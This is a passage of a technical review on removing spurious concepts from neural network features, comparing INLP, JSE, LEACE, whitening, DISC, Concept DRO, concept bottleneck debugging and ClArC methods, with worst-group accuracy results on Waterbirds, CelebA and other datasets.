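Kumar and colleagues show that the first INLP step then mixes bird and background information, and later steps cannot separate them again. Their proof assumes fixed features and a classifier with the widest possible margin, so they also tested trained language models. They first trained "clean" classifiers on texts that all had the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help predict the class. A sound removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged.

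INLP failed this test. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the concept was the presence of negation words, and INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing at every nonzero correlation tested. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping INLP early can increase the classifier's reliance on the concept. In a synthetic text task, by the time accuracy began to drop, changing the concept in a sentence shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than before INLP.

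Probe accuracy is also poor evidence of whether a concept has been removed. If birds match their backgrounds in 90% of images, a probe can predict the background with 90% accuracy from the bird alone. Kumar and colleagues found this pattern with adversarial removal, which trains the network to make a concept classifier fail. On MultiNLI, probe accuracy stopped falling at about the level achievable from the class alone, while the model still relied on negation words.

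They conjecture that any probe-based removal method will fail in similar ways. The same concern applies to projection inside trained networks, and text directions in CLIP can also overlap with the class.

### Joint subspace estimation

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, try to prevent the overlap by estimating the concept and the class together. Their method, JSE, assumes that each occupies its own set of directions and that the two sets are perpendicular. For Waterbirds, it works as follows:

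1. Fit two linear classifiers at the same time, one for the background and one for the bird, with perpendicular weight vectors.
2. If the bird direction passes the tests below, set it aside by projecting it out, then fit both classifiers again. Repeat until no further bird direction passes.
3. Test the latest background direction, which is now perpendicular to all the bird directions found. If it passes, store it, remove all stored background directions from the original vectors, and return to step 1. If it fails, stop.

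The last layer is then retrained on vectors without the stored background directions.

JSE accepts a background direction only if it predicts the background better than a constant guess does and better than it predicts the bird. INLP applies only the first test, so it can remove a direction that mostly describes the bird. JSE tests bird directions the same way, with the roles reversed. It compares prediction losses on validation images and requires significance at the 5% level.

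The tests give each of the four groups equal weight because, when 90% of birds appear on their usual background, a background direction also predicts the bird well on average and fails only in the minority groups. When Holstege and colleagues used a plain average instead, accuracy on Waterbirds was lower at high correlations. The second test can also go wrong if backgrounds are easier to recognize than birds. Holstege and colleagues correct for this by estimating the difference in difficulty from the first pair of directions and subtracting it.

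In real data, the concept and class directions may not be perpendicular. In simulated data where the angle between them was 75°, JSE removed a little of the class information and left a little of the concept information, but it still did better than the other removal methods.

### What happens as the correlation rises

The JSE paper tested the method on simulated vectors, Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the concept was "!!" at the end of the second sentence. For the image datasets, the paper fine-tuned a ResNet-50, reduced its 2,048 features to 300, removed the concept and retrained the last layer. The concept and class were uncorrelated in the test sets.

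The comparison methods were ERM, INLP, LEACE, adversarial removal and RLACE, which learns a projection against a linear classifier trained to recover the concept. The table shows worst-group accuracy as the correlation setting rises from 0.5 to 0.9. For the three real datasets, the setting is the share of images that follow the usual pairing, so 0.5 means no correlation. For the simulated data, it is the correlation coefficient between the two features, so 0.5 is a substantial correlation.

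| Method | Simulated data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSE | 81.5% → 80.3% | 87.6% → 87.8% | 80.9% → 74.4% | 81.4% → 63.4% |
| ERM | 80.8% → 68.4% | 87.3% → 72.4% | 81.3% → 55.3% | 81.5% → 49.7% |
| INLP | 55.5% → 47.1% | 87.4% → 71.8% | 81.3% → 57.4% | 81.5% → 48.1% |
| LEACE | 64.6% → 51.0% | 87.6% → 61.1% | 82.5% → 59.6% | 81.4% → 67.6% |
| RLACE | 67.7% → 52.3% | 87.5% → 57.4% | 82.0% → 57.2% | 81.5% → 61.2% |
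| Adversarial removal | – | 87.5% → 70.2% | 81.3% → 57.0% | – |

JSE stays almost level on the simulated data and Waterbirds. On Waterbirds at 0.9, every other removal method does worse than ERM, which removes nothing. The accuracy of each group at that setting shows why LEACE does so badly:

| Group | ERM | LEACE | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.4% | 61.1% | 91.9% |
| Landbird on water | 77.5% | 91.1% | 89.6% |
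| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 95.4% | 89.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 92.0% | 78.6% | 88.8% |

ERM performs worst on the minority groups and LEACE performs worst on the majority groups, as expected from the two-number example. The simulated data, where the true features are known, support the same explanation. After LEACE, a classifier could no longer predict the concept label, but a regression could still partly recover the concept feature on uncorrelated test data.

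INLP's accuracy on the simulated data fell as the sample grew, probably because a larger sample makes it easier to detect that class features also predict the concept. JSE, by contrast, performs poorly when the sample is small and the correlation is high.

LEACE beat JSE on MultiNLI at 0.9. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning mixes the two concepts in the language model's features, which would violate JSE's main assumption. But when they applied the removal methods to a clean classifier on this dataset, much as Kumar and colleagues had, JSE was the only one that did not lower accuracy.

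### Labels and the comparison with reweighting

INLP and LEACE need a concept label for each image they use to find the directions. JSE also needs each image's class label, which combines with the concept label to make a group label. If JSE uses the whole training set, it therefore needs as much annotation as group DRO, plus group labels on validation images for its tests.

The results above stop at a 90% pairing, but the standard Waterbirds dataset has 95%. Holstege and colleagues ran JSE at that level too and compared it with robust training methods, which they applied only to the last layer of the same fine-tuned network. Worst-group accuracies were as follows:

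| Method | Waterbirds, 90% | Waterbirds, 95% | CelebA, 90% | CelebA, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSE | 87.8% | 83.3% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| Reweighting by group | 87.6% | 86.4% | 77.9% | 76.2% |
| Group DRO | 85.9% | 85.1% | 75.8% | 69.4% |
| Subsampling | 78.3% | 75.4% | 75.5% | 74.6% |
| JTT | 74.9% | 62.7% | 63.4% | 50.2% |

At 95%, simple reweighting outperforms JSE by 3 points on Waterbirds and 5 on CelebA. With five runs per method and standard errors of 1.0 to 1.8 points, the Waterbirds difference could be due to chance. Still, these results give no reason to prefer JSE when every training image has a group label.

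JSE's 83.3% is also well below DFR's 92.9% on Waterbirds, but DFR used a balanced validation set, whereas Holstege and colleagues kept theirs as skewed as the training data. Their CelebA figures are not comparable with the usual ones because they trained on 4,500 images with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people.

JSE looks more useful when concept labels are scarce. It can estimate the background directions from a small labelled subset, remove them from every image, and then train the last layer on the full dataset, whereas group reweighting can use only the labelled subset. On Waterbirds with 1,000 or 500 concept labels, JSE had slightly higher worst-group accuracy on average than reweighting. On CelebA, reweighting and subsampling were better with 1,500 or 1,000 labels, but JSE was better with 500. Results varied a lot between runs, so this is only weak evidence that JSE needs fewer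 concept labels.

JSE can also remove several concepts one after another. On a version of CelebA where hair color and gender were paired 80% of the time, removing gender alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.0% across the hair and gender groups. Removing both gender and glasses lowered this to 78.7%, close to the 79.4% from reweighting all eight combinations of hair, gender and glasses.

### Whitening without removing anything

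Whitening can reduce reliance on the background without using a concept direction. In their 2026 paper on linear probes, Holstege and colleagues whiten the features and then train an ordinary classifier for the class. LEACE also whitens the features, but it then deletes a direction and undoes the whitening.

This works by changing what the penalty on large weights favors. Suppose a classifier gets a contribution of size v_k from direction k, measured after scaling that direction to variance one. If λ_k is the direction's original variance, the usual squared penalty on the weights is

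Σ v_k² / λ_k

In the earlier example, the background feature varies five times as much as the bird feature, so the penalty for relying on the background is only 1/25 of the penalty for relying on the bird. After whitening, every λ_k equals one, and the two penalties are equal.

They also prove that, in the simulation described earlier, the weights after whitening approach fixed limits as the numbers of examples and noise features grow, with more noise features than examples. With that simulation's settings, their formula gives weights of about 0.97 for the core feature and 0.004 for the spurious one. Multiplying the spurious weight by five, to account for that feature's larger size, still gives a contribution of only about 0.02 to the score.

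On Waterbirds, whitening the features of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. Standardization, which scales each feature to unit variance but leaves the correlations between features, did 23.6 points worse than whitening. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Whitening needs no concept or group labels, even for tuning, because the penalty was chosen by accuracy averaged over the classes.

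Combining whitening with DFR improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA. A likely reason is that the DFR classifier for CelebA already relied less on high-variance features.

The method assumes that the spurious feature is among those that vary most, and it can hurt performance if the class feature varies most instead. It can also inflate noise when there are about as many features as images, because some directions then have almost no variance in the sample. Scaling these directions up lets the classifier use them to memorize labels. Holstege and colleagues reduce this risk by adjusting the estimated variances before whitening.

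These experiments whitened the features before fitting the class, not before fitting a concept direction, so they don't show that whitening would make INLP or a CAV more accurate. But they provide a baseline for concept removal. A method that needs concept labels should improve on a classifier trained on whitened features, which needs none.

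## Retraining on named concepts: Discover and Cure and Concept DRO

One can use a concept direction to choose which images to add to the training set or weight more heavily, instead of projecting it out of the features. If the direction overlaps with the class, some of these choices will be wrong, but they don't delete information about the bird from the features.

### How DISC finds spurious concepts

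*Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) proposes DISC, a method that looks for spurious concepts during training and mixes pictures of them into the training images. DISC starts from a bank of 224 named concepts, such as "bamboo", "stripes" and "sofa". Wu and colleagues generated 200 images of each with Stable Diffusion, using the name as the prompt. The user picks broad categories of concept that could plausibly appear in the dataset, such as colors, textures and nature for Waterbirds.

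The user doesn't have to know which concepts are spurious. DISC assumes that a spurious concept comes and goes within a class: some photographs of cats include a bed and others don't, but all of them show a cat. It ranks the concepts as follows:

1. Train an ERM model, then cluster the images of each class by the model's features and predictions. Wu and colleagues used two or three clusters per class.
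2. Combine one cluster from each class into an "environment", so that every environment contains all the classes.
3. Fit a CAV for each concept, using 150 images of the concept and 150 images of other concepts.
4. For each environment, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. The dot product of this gradient with the CAV measures how strongly training on that environment alone would tie the concept to each class.
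5. Assign each concept to the class with the highest total score, and compute the variance of its scores for that class across the environments.

Wu and colleagues call this variance the concept sensitivity. Suppose training on one environment would move the "cat" weights by 0.9 along the "bed" direction, and training on another would move them by 0.1. The variance is 0.16. If the movements along the "paw" direction are 0.6 and 0.4, the variance is 0.01, so "bed" looks much more likely than "paw" to be spurious.

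DISC fails if the spurious concept never varies. If every cat in the training set were on a bed, "bed" would be as stable as the cat itself, and DISC could not identify which of the two was spurious.

### How DISC changes the training images

DISC draws concept images in proportion to their sensitivity. If "bed" and "paw" were the only concepts assigned to cats, 94% of the images drawn for cats would show beds. It then mixes these images into the other classes:

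X′ = λX + (1 − λ)X_c

Here X might be a photograph of a dog and X_c a picture of a bed. The number λ is random, between 0 and 1, and averages 0.5. The blended image keeps the label "dog". Beds now appear with dogs as well as cats, so beds are less useful for predicting the class.

The network may stop using one spurious cue and start using another, so DISC recomputes the CAVs and sensitivities in every epoch. It also changes which clusters it combines into environments. Wu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, DISC has a lower test error than ERM in a simplified linear model. They assume that the network already represents the concepts well, that each class has its own spurious concepts, and that these concepts vary enough between environments.

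### DISC compared with group DRO

Wu and colleagues tested DISC on four datasets. One of them, FMoW, contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, grouped by world region. The table shows worst-group accuracy for every dataset except ISIC.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | FMoW | ISIC (average AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 62.1% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| ERM with data augmentation | 76.4% | 65.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
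| JTT | 86.7% | 64.6% | 33.4% | 33.8% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 66.0% | 30.8% | 36.4% |
| DISC | 88.7% | 73.5% | 36.1% | 55.1% |

On Waterbirds, DISC also gives extra weight to the minority groups, because Wu and colleagues found that this made the results more stable. That requires group labels for the training images. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore lists DISC among the methods that use group labels for both training and validation. Even with these labels, DISC scored 1.9 points below group DRO. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the images in the concept bank don't quite match the backgrounds in the dataset.

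It is also unclear how much the concepts contributed on Waterbirds. DISC reached 88.7%, compared with 76.2% for upweighting the minority groups without concept images in the same experiments. But Idrissi and colleagues reached 87.6% with well-tuned reweighting.

The MetaShift result is better evidence for DISC, which used no group labels for training there. The training images in this version of the dataset show cats with sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes. The test images show both animals with shelves, which never appear in training. Group DRO can balance the four training groups, but none of them shows a dog on a sofa or a cat on a bench. DISC can roughly approximate these missing combinations by blending images. Its lead of 7.5 points is larger than the sampling error of about 3 points for the 201 cats and 259 dogs in the test set.

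The ISIC experiment uses a harder version of the skin-lesion task than the one with colored patches alone. It has seven spurious attributes, including rulers, hair, ink and gel bubbles. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random malignant lesion higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%. Most methods scored well below 50% because the test sets reverse the correlations in the training data. DISC's 55.1% is far better than group DRO's 36.4%, but only slightly better than guessing and much too low to be useful for diagnosis.

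Group DRO was also at a disadvantage on ISIC because Wu and colleagues gave it group labels only for the presence of hair, not for rulers or ink. Labelling all seven attributes would split the 1,826 training images into more than a hundred groups, many of them nearly empty. DISC avoids this problem, but the experiment doesn't show that DISC would beat group DRO with complete labels.

On FMoW, the lead over ERM with ordinary data augmentation is only 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs.

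### How much the choice of concepts matters

Mixing any unrelated picture into a training image could make a network more robust, so Wu and colleagues also tested DISC with randomly chosen concepts. In another version, they computed the sensitivities only once, from the ERM model. In a third, they dropped the mixing and instead gave less weight to images whose features aligned with the sensitive concepts.

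| Version | Waterbirds | MetaShift | FMoW | ISIC (average AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DISC | 88.7% | 72.6% | 36.1% | 55.1% |
| Random concepts | 85.9% | 64.5% | 32.1% | 49.3% |
| Sensitivities never updated | 86.5% | 68.3% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| Reweighting instead of mixing | 81.4% | 62.5% | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The figure for full DISC on MetaShift is slightly lower here than in the main results. Choosing the right concepts matters most on that dataset, where using random concepts instead lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, to below that of ordinary data augmentation. On Waterbirds, random concepts lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points. On ISIC, random colors and textures raised AUROC from 36.4% to 49.3%, about two thirds of DISC's total gain over ERM. Much of DISC's gain on ISIC probably comes from covering the images with varied patterns, whether or not they resemble rulers or gel bubbles.

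Reweighting did no better than ERM on MetaShift and ISIC. This is unsurprising for MetaShift, which has no images that break the pairing and could receive more weight.

The concept bank doesn't need to contain the exact spurious attribute. It has no "ruler", but "stripes", which look like a ruler's markings, had the second-highest sensitivity on ISIC. When Wu and colleagues deleted "sofa" and "bed" from the bank for MetaShift, DISC selected "bedrooms" and "fireplace" instead, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Deleting "bamboo" and "forest" for Waterbirds lowered it by 0.9 points.

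A later paper, *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (2024), reports higher accuracy on MetaShift with its concept-based method than with either DISC or group DRO.

### Concept DRO

If the user already knows what the spurious attribute is, there is no need to search a bank for it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, define the attribute with a small set of example images and use them to guess the group of every training image. Their method, Concept DRO, works as follows on Waterbirds:

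1. Train an ERM model.
2. Generate 50 pictures of land and 50 of water. Yang and colleagues used the Stable Diffusion prompts "A photo of bamboo trees" and "A photo of broadleaf trees" for land, and "A photo of ocean" and "A photo of lake" for water.
3. Fit a CAV that separates the two sets in the ERM model's features.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the CAV and each training and validation image. Split the scores into two clusters, and label the cluster with the higher average "land" and the other "water".
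5. Combine these labels with the known classes to get four pseudo-groups, then run group DRO on them.

The concept images show scenery, so they do not pair waterbirds with water. This avoids one cause of the overlap between concept and class directions, but some overlap may remain because the network that produces the features was trained on the skewed dataset.

Yang and colleagues compared Concept DRO with group DRO on true labels and with GEORGE, which clusters the ERM features within each class and runs group DRO on the clusters. All figures are worst-group accuracies. The last column is for handwritten digits whose color nearly always matches the class in training, as in the earlier test of DFR.

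| Method | Human group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.9% | 88.9% | 74.7% |
| JTT | Validation | 83.8% | 81.5% | 74.5% |
| Concept DRO | None | 88.8% | 88.0% | 69.3% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 54.9% | 76.4% |
| ERM | None | 62.6% | 47.7% | 0.0% |

Replacing the true labels with pseudo-labels lowered performance by only 1.1 points on Waterbirds and 0.9 on CelebA, even though the user supplied just 100 concept images per dataset. The drop was larger on the digits, where GEORGE did better because the colors form clear clusters on their own.

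The pseudo-labels had many errors. On Waterbirds, their average precision (the share of images assigned to a group that belong to it) was 76.3%, and their average recall (the share of a group's images that the method found) was 83.9%. Yang and colleagues report higher figures for the validation set, with 88.6% precision and 86.4% recall.

Precision is hard to achieve for a small group. If the method wrongly labelled 5% of the 1,057 waterbirds on water as "land", it would add 53 images to the 56 that really show waterbirds on land. But about half of this pseudo-group would be waterbirds on land, compared with 5% of all waterbirds, so giving it more weight would still help, as it did with JTT's rough selection of images. This may be why group DRO works nearly as well with these labels.

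Concept DRO also gets some indirect help from group labels, because its second training stage uses the same strong penalties that Sagawa and colleagues used for group DRO. A user with a new dataset would have to choose the penalty strength without group labels or an earlier study to copy from.

### Fewer images and vaguer prompts

Yang and colleagues reduced the total number of concept images from 200 to 4. With 40 images, Concept DRO remained competitive with methods that use group labels for validation. With only four, two of land and two of water, it still beat GEORGE on Waterbirds and CelebA. So few images can be enough because the ERM features already separate land from water, and the images are needed only to identify the direction that separates them.

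The content of the images matters much more than their number, as the following worst-group accuracies show:

| Source of the 100 concept images | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset itself | 89.3% | 87.2% |
| Specific prompts ("bamboo trees", "female celebrity face") | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Less specific prompts ("landbird habitat", "female celebrity") | 80.1% | 87.2% |
| Vague prompts ("land background", "female person") | 53.1% | 75.6% |

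On Waterbirds, the result with vague prompts was 9.5 points below ERM. The strong penalty probably contributed, as it did for ERM, because bad pseudo-labels would put the extra weight on the wrong images.

Yang and colleagues conclude that users don't need to choose the images carefully. That seems right for CelebA, but on Waterbirds even the "habitat" prompts scored 9.2 points lower than images from the dataset. Writing the best prompts required knowing that the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. A user could learn this by looking through the dataset, which is much less work than labelling thousands of images.

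A bad set of concept images would also be hard to detect. Concept DRO chooses the final model by its accuracy on the worst pseudo-group in the validation set. If the pseudo-labels are wrong, this accuracy estimate is wrong too, and the user might not notice that the repair had made the model worse. Checking a small sample of pseudo-labels by hand would reduce this risk.

### Other sources of pseudo-group labels

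Concept-based labels can replace human ones in other robust training methods. Yang and colleagues used them in Correct-n-Contrast, which trains a network to give similar features to images of the same class from different groups. Replacing the true labels with concept-based ones lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.7% to 86.2% on Waterbirds and from 88.4% to 87.2% on CelebA.

The concept can also be a word. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) describes biases with keywords, uses them to infer a group label for each image, and runs group DRO with the inferred labels. It reports better worst-group accuracy than group DRO with the dataset's own labels, possibly because the dataset's labels contain mistakes. *ViG-Bias* (2024) adds visual explanations to the keyword search, then assigns images to groups by zero-shot classification. *Debiased Prompt Tuning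 in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) also infers the spurious attribute, using a vision-language model and text descriptions. Delzer and Bender consider labels from clustered heatmaps.

CoBalT, Arefin and colleagues' method, automatically groups the regions of each image into concepts, without needing words or example images. It then samples the concepts equally often and balances the classes within each one. Using its inferred groups to decide when to stop training, it reached 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA. This matches SAGE on Waterbirds and beats it by 3.5 points on CelebA, with neither method using human group labels.

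### Rejecting concepts in a bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model first computes a score for each concept in a list, such as "hooked beak" or "forest", and then predicts the class from those scores alone, usually with a linear layer. The concepts are visible from the start, so a person checking a bird classifier can read the list and reject any concept that isn't part of the bird, such as "forest".

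Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, turn these rejections into a training method called CBDebug. After removing the rejected concepts, it takes three steps:

1. Record how strongly each rejected concept scored on every training image. These scores serve as a substitute for group labels.
2. Give each image a weight that reduces the link between these scores and the class.
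3. Mix rejected concepts into some images, mainly those with low weights, and retrain the model.

CBDebug finds the weights by copying the data and shuffling the copy's class labels, which breaks any link between class and background. It then trains a classifier to distinguish shuffled examples from real ones. If the classifier assigns probability p that an example is shuffled, that example's weight is p/(1 − p). A waterbird with a high "bamboo" score is rare in the real data but more common after shuffling, so it gets a large weight.

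With perfect background labels, the ideal weight for a group would be the number of images expected if class and background were independent, divided by the actual number. Waterbirds on land would have about 825 images instead of 56, which gives a weight of 14.7. The table compares these ideal weights with the averages that CBDebug assigned after one person's rejections.

| Group | Ideal weight | Average weight in CBDebug |
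|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The weights correct only part of the imbalance. The mixing step is meant to correct more of it, but it is less targeted than in DISC because CBDebug picks at random from all the rejected concepts. An image of a waterbird on water may therefore have more water mixed into it.

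### Removing concepts compared with retraining

Enouen and Galhotra ran six sessions in which computer science graduate students rejected concepts from two kinds of model. PIP-Net learns image patches as its concepts and used roughly 100 to 200 of them. Post-hoc CBM scores text concepts with CLIP and used only about 10 to 30. The MetaShift data in these experiments contrasts indoor with outdoor scenes, so the results are not comparable with those for DISC. Worst-group accuracies were as follows:

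| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Removal and reweighting | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

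Removal alone slightly improved PIP-Net but seriously harmed Post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that Post-hoc CBM, with so few concepts, had relied on the background rather than on useful features of the bird, so little useful information remained after the removal.

After ordinary retraining, the model often relied on the background again. The students had seen only the concepts that the model was using, such as "beach", "lake" and "forest". When these were removed, the retrained model started using "water" and "bamboo", which were still in its concept bank. After CBDebug, the five most important concepts for each class all described birds.

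CBDebug's results on Post-hoc CBM vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points on Waterbirds. Two students reviewing the same Waterbirds model agreed on only 51.4% of the text concepts to reject. When GPT-3.5-turbo chose which concepts to reject instead, CBDebug reached 58.3% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

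These figures are well below those for robust training. CBDebug's best result on Waterbirds, 79.4%, is lower than the 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues got from ERM after tuning it with group-labelled validation images. The two studies used different networks, and Enouen and Galhotra didn't test group DRO or DFR on theirs. They tested JTT on PIP-Net, tuned without group labels, and it reached only 71.7%, about the same as the original model.

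*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) also found that removing concepts from a concept bottleneck model needs to be followed by retraining. Deleting the background concepts from a Waterbirds model raised accuracy by 39.7 points for landbirds on water, but lowered it by 23.2 points for waterbirds on land and 53.2 points for waterbirds on water. The model had learned its remaining weights together with the deleted ones, so without them it apparently answered "landbird" too often. Retraining on bird concepts alone raised worst-group accuracy by 6 to 13 points across the models and settings tested.

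*CHOQOLATE* (2026) reports a more favorable result for removal. In its bottleneck model, setting the weights of known spurious concepts to zero after training worked about as well as leaving those concepts out from the start. The repaired model performed comparably to group DRO on Waterbirds, but group DRO was best on CelebA. Removal can work without retraining, probably when the model has already learned to use enough concepts that describe the class.

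Even leaving out every background concept from the start doesn't guarantee a robust model. The 2024 paper whose method outperformed DISC on MetaShift built bottleneck models for Waterbirds from a list with no spurious concepts. Worst-group accuracy still dropped significantly when CLIP supplied the concept scores. The drop was much smaller with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. CLIP may score a concept such as "webbed feet" higher when the picture contains water. If so, deleting "water" from the list would not remove the background's effect on the scores.

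## Concept vectors against group DRO when counterexamples are scarce

Group DRO and DFR have little to learn from when there are only a handful of minority images. A concept vector might work better, because the images are only needed to estimate one direction. Delzer and Bender compared the two approaches in this situation by applying five repair methods to the same biased classifiers: group DRO, DFR, two methods that use concept vectors, and one that generates new images.

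### Eight training images per minority group

The study uses five image collections:

| Collection | Class | Spurious attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small red square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Tumor or healthy tissue | Hospital, visible as a color cast |
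| Follicles | Growing or primordial follicle | Size of the follicle |

These images show follicles, the structures that hold egg cells, in rat ovaries. A growing follicle has more layers of cells around the egg than a primordial one. It is usually larger too, so a network can classify most follicles by size alone.

Every collection except Follicles comes in two versions, which makes nine datasets. Each version has 800 training and 200 validation images, split evenly between the classes. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class follows the usual pairing, so two groups are rare. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two values of the spurious attribute and 98% of the other class shares one value, so only one group is rare. Each rare group in both versions has 8 training images and 2 validation images. Follicles has 1,507 images in total, including 117 in its smallest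 group, the small growing follicles.

Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on each dataset with ERM, starting from random weights rather than ImageNet weights. On symmetric Squares, the network classified every training image correctly but only 1.8% of the worst group in the test set. Its average group accuracy, the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies, was 51.1%, because it got nearly all the majority test images right and nearly all the minority ones wrong.

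### P-ClArC: projecting out the cue

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) introduced a family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language, and researchers in this area use the name for classifiers that rely on spurious cues.

The projective version, P-ClArC, inserts a projection into a trained network as an extra layer. It replaces the activations x at that point with

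x − (v·x)v + (v·z)v

Here v is the CAV for the cue, scaled to length one, and z is the average activation vector of images without the cue. The first two terms are the ordinary projection. The last term sets the cue level of every image to the average for images without the cue. In the earlier example, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), projection gave (0.8, −0.6). If v·z is 0.5, P-ClArC adds (0.3, 0.4), and the result is (1.1, −0.2).

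Delzer and Bender then fine-tuned the layers after the projection. The earlier layers have to stay fixed, or the network could learn to represent the cue along a new direction that the projection doesn't remove.

An alternative, A-ClArC, sets the cue's level in every image to what is normal for images with the cue, then fine-tunes the network to ignore the cue. Delzer and Bender left it out because it differs from P-ClArC only in the choice of the target level z. For an attribute such as gender, neither value is naturally the "clean" one.

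P-ClArC changes every image, including those without the cue, so it can damage the class signal if the cue and class directions overlap. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) found this damage on clean images and proposed applying the projection only under certain conditions. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) tested both versions on HyperKvasir, a set of endoscopy images, with an artificial timestamp as the cue. Accuracy on clean images was 83% with the plain projection and 97% with the conditional one. Both reached 92% on images with the timestamp. Delzer and Bender tested only the plain version.

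### RR-ClArC: penalizing sensitivity to the cue

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, proposed Right Reason ClArC, or RR-ClArC. It leaves the activations alone and fine-tunes the network to stop responding to the cue. The loss becomes

classification loss + λ (∇ₐ[m·f(a)] · v)²

The vector a holds the activations at a chosen layer, and f is the rest of the network, which turns them into one score per class. The gradient ∇ₐ describes how the scores change when each activation changes slightly. Its dot product with the cue direction v measures how much the scores change when the activations move in that direction. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

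Suppose the gradient is (3, 1) and v is again (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 2.6, so the penalty is 6.76λ. If fine-tuning changed the gradient to (4, −3), the dot product and the penalty would both be zero, even though the score would still depend on both activations.

If f is a single linear layer, the gradient of a class score is the weight vector w. A very large λ then forces w·v to zero, as does retraining after a projection. A smaller λ lets the score keep some dependence on v, which can help if v points partly towards the class. When f has several layers, the penalty only limits how the network responds to small changes around the training images.

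The vector m has one entry per class and selects which scores to correct. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to ImageNet pictures of tench and corrected only the tench score, so the network could still use similar features to recognize a digital clock. Projection, which affects all classes at once, lowered accuracy on clocks and related classes. To correct every class, they set the entries of m to 1 or −1 at random for each image.

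Both ClArC methods depend on the quality of the CAV. Dreyer and colleagues tested this quality by adding a cue to images and comparing the average change in activations with CAVs computed in different ways. The covariance-based CAV had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the true change, compared with less than 0.6 for the weights of a linear classifier. A classifier's weights point in the direction that best separates images with the cue from images without it, and that direction depends on the noise in the activations as well as on the cue.

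The RR-ClArC experiments covered four datasets with three networks each. On images with the cue, RR-ClArC was more accurate than P-ClArC in 11 of the 12 cases and tied in the other. P-ClArC sometimes failed badly; on ISIC with an EfficientNet, it lowered accuracy on clean images from 84.2% to 19.7%. The experiments did not include group DRO or DFR, so they don't show whether the ClArC methods are better than robust training.

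### CFKD: generating the missing images

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) fills the rare groups with generated images. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, introduced it. A counterfactual is a slightly changed version of an image that gets a different prediction from the classifier. In the version that Delzer and Bender used, CFKD works as follows:

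1. Train an image generator, here a diffusion model, on the same skewed images as the classifier.
2. Generate four counterfactuals for every training and validation image.
3. Ask a teacher, either a person or another model, whether the class really changed.
4. If it didn't, add the new image to the data with its original label. If it did, discard the image.
5. Fine-tune the classifier's last layer on the enlarged dataset.

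Suppose the classifier relies on the watermark and the original image shows an unsmiling person with a faint watermark. The easiest way to change the prediction to "smiling" is to make the watermark more opaque. The person still isn't smiling, so the teacher labels the edited image "not smiling". The edited image is then added to the training data, in a minority group that had only eight images.

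The generator has to make small, realistic changes that a person can understand. Delzer and Bender used SCE, which changes one feature at a time and avoids making the same change to an image twice. The choice of generator strongly affects accuracy. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) replaced SCE with three older methods. On Camelyon17, CFKD reached an average group accuracy of 78.7% with SCE, but with the older methods it did not improve on the uncorrected model's 55.3%.

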